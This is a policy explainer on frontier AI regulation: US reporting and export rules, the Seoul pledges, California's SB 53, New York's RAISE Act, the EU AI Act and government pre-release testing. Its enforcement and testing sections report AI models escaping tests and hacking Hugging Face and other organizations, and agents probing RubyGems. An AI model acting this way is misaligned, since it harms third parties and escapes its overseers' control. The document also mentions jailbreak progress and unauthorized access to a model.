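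BIS argued that AI had become part of the defense industry. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI models, so BIS said the government needed to know which models American companies were building, whether those models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The government also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said in a BIS (2024) statement that the reports would build on its "long history" of defense industry surveys. Bullock points out that BIS had surveyed artificial intelligence in 1994.

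The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the proposal a misuse of emergency powers, arguing that AI was not an emergency. It also objected that the reports would continue indefinitely and put trade secrets at risk. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, also criticized Biden's use of a Cold War defense law to impose testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, when he signed a renewal of the act but complained that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business.

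Bullock replies that these are better arguments about policy than about law. Nothing in the act limits surveys to a single occasion or its use to military production. Presidents of both parties have used it for other purposes, including to keep natural gas flowing to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on AI companies would cause controversy, but thought "the authority it presents is strong."

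The text seems to favor Bullock on the basic power to ask questions, since Biden, unlike Truman, could rely on a statute, and that statute mentions reports. The link between particular questions and defense was weaker. Asking how many companies can supply a certain kind of model is traditional in industrial surveys. Asking whether a model can copy itself is further from that tradition, and BIS had to justify it by pointing to what an adversary might do with the model. A challenger might also have invoked the major questions doctrine, though it would be hard to argue that 5,000 hours of paperwork has great economic significance. No court ruled on these issues.

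The companies with the best standing to sue did not want to sue. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, and careful handling of sensitive information. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only standardized questions about national security. The software trade association SIIA (2024) accepted that Commerce had a role but objected to quarterly reports. Others wanted BIS to collect more. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed a channel for voluntary reports from individual employees and outside parties.

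### Revocation

At the end of October 2024, Bullock expected the reporting requirements to stay unless the next administration scrapped them. Donald Trump won the election a week later. He revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and 101 days after the comment period closed. As of February 2026, BIS had still not finalized its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

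The rule had never become final, so the new administration could leave it unfinished and had nothing to repeal. The Biden administration had taken more than ten months to publish the proposal. If it had published it in the spring of 2024, it might have had time to finalize the rule, and Trump's officials would then have needed a new rulemaking to remove the duty formally.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

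### The AI diffusion rule

A final rule might not have helped much, judging by what happened to another Biden measure. On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which required licenses to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and to export the weights of the most advanced models. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) described the controls on weights as the first export controls on AI models.

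The export rule's legal basis was much firmer than that of the reporting proposal. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress authorized the president to control exports for national security, mainly through the Commerce Department, and allowed the department to require licenses. BIS also issued the rule as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered comments. It took effect on January 13, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15.

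Two days before that deadline, Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status." Jeffery Kessler, the new head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, and the department promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

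The formal repeal did not come for 18 months, and until then exporters faced a rule that was legally in effect but that nobody enforced. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, said at an advisory committee meeting in June 2025, "Either fix it or don't" (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say*, 2025). She said she would advise companies to follow the published rule.

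Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce could do this by press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the blanket decision not to enforce was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO also found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect.

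The decision left exporters with a legal risk, although it did not restart enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case under the export statute. A later administration could in theory pursue a company for exports made while Commerce was not enforcing the rule, though the company could reply that it had relied on the department's announcement.

A draft replacement went to other agencies for review in late February 2026. By March it had disappeared from the government's regulatory tracker without explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Commerce repealed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in a new rule about foreign companies that use American chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal removed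 the control on model weights. Commerce kept the worldwide reach of its controls on certain chips made abroad, as well as an exception for chip manufacturing. It also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The statute allowed Commerce to require licenses but did not oblige it to require these particular ones. A new president who disliked the rule could therefore stop enforcing it immediately and leave the legal work for later.

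### What remained after the repeal

The repeal ended the duty to report on frontier models, along with the order's thresholds and the plan for quarterly notices. The government had already received the answers to the January 2024 survey, but the law keeps them confidential. Work that agencies had finished under Biden's order did not automatically lapse, because Trump had ordered a case-by-case review. He also ordered revisions within 60 days to two White House memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. A separate Biden order on building AI data centers, signed on January 14, 2025, stayed in force until Trump revoked it that July.

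The repeal affected the voluntary arrangements less. The July 2023 promises remained in place, and the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers, stayed open and became CAISI in June 2025. Section 705 remains law, so a president could still use it to survey AI developers again.

Trump returned to some of the same tasks in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that parts of the order resemble Biden's, but that its oversight of frontier models is voluntary and developers do not need a license or advance approval.

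## The Seoul summit pledges and the laws of California, New York and the European Union

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Congress has not turned any of the companies' promises into law, but California, New York and the European Union have each legislated on this one. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large developer that ignores its own framework.

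### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there (Total Telecom), and four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not yet given the British testers that access (Computer Weekly, 2024).

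Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the companies had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, and Zhipu.ai in China. More organizations had joined by February 7, 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

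The Seoul text repeats all eight White House commitments in a single sentence and in the same order. The new part was each company's promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds, the levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it reduced them, and explain how the company had chosen them. It also had to describe the safeguards that would keep a model below the thresholds and the steps the company would take if a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the thresholds.

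Larkfield, the imaginary developer, might set its threshold at the ability to help someone with no training in biology make a dangerous virus. It would test each new model for that ability. If a model had it, Larkfield would add safeguards and ask testers to try to get around them. If the testers kept succeeding, Larkfield would hold the model back, a step that the White House commitments did not include.

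Larkfield itself would still choose the threshold and decide whether a model had reached it. Home governments have input only "as appropriate." Signers may change their approach if they publish their reasons, and California and New York later enacted a very similar clause.

### The February 2025 deadline

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before signing the Seoul commitments, Google only a few days before. Naver published one in June 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within days of the deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on February 10, 2025, and xAI released a draft. At least nine of the original sixteen signatories therefore had a framework more or less on time. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had published nothing comparable.

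The xAI draft applied only to future models not yet in development, and in it the company promised a revised version within three months. xAI missed that deadline and published the final framework in August 2025, after releasing a new flagship model, Grok 4.

Critics also accused companies that had met the deadline of breaking the commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers called this a breach in an open letter that August. Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's institute, had examined the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. The Seoul text partly supports that answer, because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most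 advanced models." Nobody had the authority to decide whether either company had broken the commitments.

The Paris summit focused more on investment and public benefit than on safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. In New Delhi in February 2026, companies also made voluntary promises to publish aggregate data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

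### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has the full text. The law covers any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and it expressly counts fine-tuning and other later training. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

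A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. Most of these also appear in the Seoul pledges, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside testers, security for model weights, and internal governance. The framework must also cover the risks of models used only in-house. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. False or misleading statements about compliance are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

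California's law leaves out one Seoul promise, that a developer will hold back a model it cannot make safe. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy," and the company then has to do what it described. The attorney general can enforce a rule against releasing a model above a certain threshold only if Larkfield's framework contains one.

In California, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. It also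 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a hospital's computers and caused $200 million in damage would not count if it hurt no one and did not deceive its developer.

The public cannot obtain the incident reports under the state's records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary with the names removed. Developers may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks for reporting dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities.

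Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause mentions only large developers. If Larkfield trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but had only $300 million in revenue, it would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it violates California law if it falls short of that standard. The clause could therefore make even federal guidance enforceable against a company that chose to follow it.

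### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace the whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the compromise used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and complained in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity." She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026,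 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban on risky releases and cuts fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Its definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident match California's, so the $200 million hospital attack would not count in New York either.

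New York's reports are due much sooner, though. A developer has 72 hours after it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. If Larkfield learned of an incident at noon on March 1, it would have to report it to New York by noon on March 4 and to California by March 16.

New York also has something closer to a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that may write rules and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay the office's costs, and those that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. California's emergency office has no general power to write such rules, so most changes there need a new bill. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law that is also built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the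 Frontier* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk," and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for providers. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay."

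The Act contains little detail on how to do any of this. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides more. Under its safety chapter, signers commit to a framework with risk tiers and safeguards, much like the one in the Seoul text, and promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Seoul pledge ended with a similar condition, which California and New York left out of their laws. Signers of the code also agree to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

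The Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. A signer can point to the Code to show that it complies, while a company that refuses has to show it some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

| | Seoul commitments | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
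| Who is covered | Companies that signed | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Publish a framework? | Promised by February 2025 | Required | Required | Code signers give it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where needed |
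| Follow it? | Promised | Required | Required | Promised in the Code; the Act itself requires companies to reduce risks |
| Deadline for incident reports | None | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher |
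| In force | May 2024 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

For a company with $40 billion in yearly sales, the European Union's maximum fine of 3% of sales would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

### How a company can rewrite its own framework

California and New York require a company to follow its framework but let the company decide what the framework contains. A large developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official approves the change, and neither law sets a standard for the justification. A developer can therefore remove a rule it finds inconvenient and comply fully with the rest of its framework.

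Companies can remove major commitments from their own safety frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its first framework, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, even if no other company paused. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it promises regular public reports on the risks of its models. It still expects to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

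Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest protections without government help, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped in 2023. The first argument is serious and the most important, but it applies to almost any precaution that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, and a commitment that lapses when competitors speed up gives little protection when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. OpenAI had already added a related exception in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

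*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 calling for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it objected to pausing on its own.

The February change probably broke no law. Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and the commitment to pause was in its older voluntary policy. If the commitment had been in the California framework, Anthropic could have removed it the same way, by publishing a justification. It is more doubtful that the change was consistent with the Seoul commitments. The signers promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but they also reserved the right to change their approach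 and explain why.

These laws may also encourage companies to promise less. Before 2026, a company that fell short of an ambitious framework faced only criticism. Now it can be sued for breaking a specific promise in the California document, while a vague promise is hard to break. There is no good evidence yet on how strong this effect is, and a $1 million fine is unlikely to worry the largest developers much.

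European signers can also rewrite their frameworks, but must explain the changes to the AI Office. Rewriting a framework doesn't change the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the Commission can still find the new version inadequate. California's attorney general has no comparable power.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for extra safeguards in such cases to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework and that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber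 risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous." Companies that write their own rules can leave them unclear, then rely on their own interpretation when accused of breaking them.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That August, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, and cited consumer protection law, which is much older than SB 53.

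Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after such incidents.

European officials have gone further. On August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand information and access to models, to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, and to seek fines. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, asking how they secure their models, let outsiders test them, and monitor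 them after release.

The Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a May 2026 incident in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had made that incident public. OpenAI said that its agents had only done harmless tasks and collected public information there, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly, and notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), even the duty to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face may not extend to future cases.

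OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organizations during testing, had both voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies."

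If the Commission opens a case, the main legal dispute will probably be about the AI Act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation," built around the moment when a company puts something on the market, which makes its reach over unreleased models uncertain. The Commission says the duty to reduce systemic risk begins with a model's main training run and lasts until the model is retired. That seems the better reading for risk assessment, since a company that waited until release to assess a model would miss the dangers of testing it. The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model that was never on sale is less clear.

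### Did the Seoul summit cause these laws?

The timing suggests that the summit deserves little credit. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before Seoul. In February 2024, three months before companies signed the Seoul commitments, Wiener introduced SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required developers of frontier models to write safety protocols. It would have imposed heavier duties than SB 53 does, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

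SB 53 also has a clear domestic origin. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* attributes the new transparency rules to that group's recommendations. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. New York's law is weak evidence that Seoul had a separate influence there, because so much of the law's final text came from California.

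Still, the summit probably influenced what companies did as well as how the laws were worded. Both state laws open with a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice," but that not all of them published enough. In early 2024 only a few companies had frameworks. Several more frameworks appeared within days of the Paris deadline, which is hard to explain if the companies were all acting on their own schedules. This is stronger evidence of an effect than any for the White House commitments of 2023. When California's legislators returned to the subject in 2025, they could require something that most of the affected companies already did, which was much easier to defend than SB 1047 had been.

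That may also have influenced what the legislators asked for. A law built on existing frameworks requires little extra of the companies and leaves them in charge of writing and changing those frameworks. Without Seoul, California would probably still have passed a law on frontier models after the veto, though perhaps one that relied less on documents the companies write. The summit had less influence in Europe, where the Act already contained the duties and the Seoul text mainly gave the drafters of the Code a model for how companies could meet them.

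## Government testing of models before release, by agreement

Government testing of models before public release began in the United States under Biden. It survived the repeal of his executive order and grew under Trump. American testers have mostly had to work with the models that developers chose to hand over, whereas the European Commission can demand access to a model even if its developer objects.

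### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency (NIST), announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study what the models could do, what risks they posed and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

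NIST's announcement did not define a "major" model or specify how long testers would have, which tests they would run, or whether they would publish the results. The institute got no say in whether a company released a model. The announcement also gave no terms for ending the agreements, but they were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. Either company could therefore have stopped sending models without breaking a legal duty, and the institute could have stopped testing them.

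The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Under the White House AI plan released the next month, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, help write guidelines for agencies that do their own testing of AI systems, and bring researchers together at least twice a year to compare testing methods.

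On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Amazon and Meta, which had signed the White House commitments in 2023, were not among the five.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had still not released. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. If an ordinary model refuses to plan a cyberattack, testers learn something about its safeguards but little about what it could do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. NIST did not list the evaluations or describe what any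 developer had changed because of them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed its model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

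No official had required any of this, and the restriction depended on Anthropic's security. A group on the chat service Discord soon got into the model by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organizations, the White House objected, citing national security and asking whether the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

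The Trump administration, which had dismissed most AI safety measures, began to consider testing requirements. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about Mythos and similar models. Officials were discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

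Anthropic's Mythos probably did more to bring about Trump's June executive order than the two years of testing agreements before it. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked with the government for ten weeks, up to June 30, as officials developed the approach in the order. That work therefore began around April 21, two weeks after the company disclosed Mythos. Like Project Glasswing, the order addresses the danger of hacking by giving selected defenders early access.

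### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, then canceled the event. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead," PBS reported. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump signed the order on June 2 without a ceremony.

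Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up a testing system: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The departments had to consult several White House officials and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department. Section 3 does not mention CAISI.

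The system applies to "covered frontier models," those whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The agencies measure those abilities with a classified benchmark, and after consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make a virus would not be covered.

Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was a crude measure of danger, but developers could calculate for themselves whether a model met it. Under Trump's threshold, which is closer to what officials worry about, developers have to ask the government whether a model is covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that classification also gives officials some freedom to widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

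Under the order, a developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government has access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners, and that release may come well before the public one.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, plans to give a covered model to 20 banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1. The government's window could open at most 30 days before the first release, on August 2, which is about two months before the public release. Larkfield could also wait until August 30 to offer the model. The order refers only to "the Federal Government" and does not list the agencies that may examine the model during the window. Their access is subject to rules on confidentiality,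 security, intellectual property and use.

If the testers found that the model could hack into a bank, they could warn Larkfield, but they could not use section 3 to delay the release. The section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It leaves in place the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

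### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected Glasswing partners. British government testers had examined Fable early and made some progress toward a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden behavior. In the same week, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House had curbed CAISI, by then the US government's main AI testing unit.

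On June 12 the government put export controls on both models and barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic replied that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code.

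The government did not publish its order or the legal basis for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that officials most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind Biden's AI diffusion rule. The act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about chips going to China, but it had never used one this broadly.

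Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks on a fix. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a group of American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls.

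The release came with conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet these commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and supply computing power for the tests.

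These promises resemble a testing agreement, but Anthropic made them to get its products back on the market. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Other developers could see what might happen if they turned down a similar request. A company may still be legally free to refuse a review, but it has less freedom in practice if Commerce can shut down its model the next week.

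### What other reviews are known

By late June, before anyone ordered it to, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on June 26 that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal." OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. On July 21, Google announced that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

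In September the US government was among the first testers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as "critical," the highest level in its safety framework, and kept the most dangerous ones out of the public version. That version could review code and fix flaws but refused to write even a small program to show that a flaw was real. OpenAI may have imposed that restriction under its own framework, without any demand from the government.

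| Model | What the government did | Known length | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls after release; CAISI tested the safeguards | 18 days under controls | New classifier; Mythos returned in stages |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the first release | At least 13 days between limited and public release | Later public launch |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Had access before release | Not disclosed | None disclosed |
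| GPT-6 Astra | Was among the first testers | Not disclosed | Fewer hacking abilities in the public version, probably by OpenAI's own choice |

Outsiders can connect a change in the product to the government's involvement only for Anthropic's models, and that involvement began after release. An official request delayed GPT-5.6, but nobody has published what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. All three cases through July came before the government had finished the system that Trump ordered in June.

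### The unpublished framework

The administration finalized its voluntary tests by August 3, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked other companies during testing. A White House official did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day officials went over the framework with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller companies.

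Only companies in the process would get to read the framework, and those that had not been invited did not know what was in it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that Trump's order did not require publication, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. As of September 10, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

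Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported his remarks and added that the reason for the secrecy was unclear. Officials might have had security concerns, or might not have wanted advice from outside researchers.

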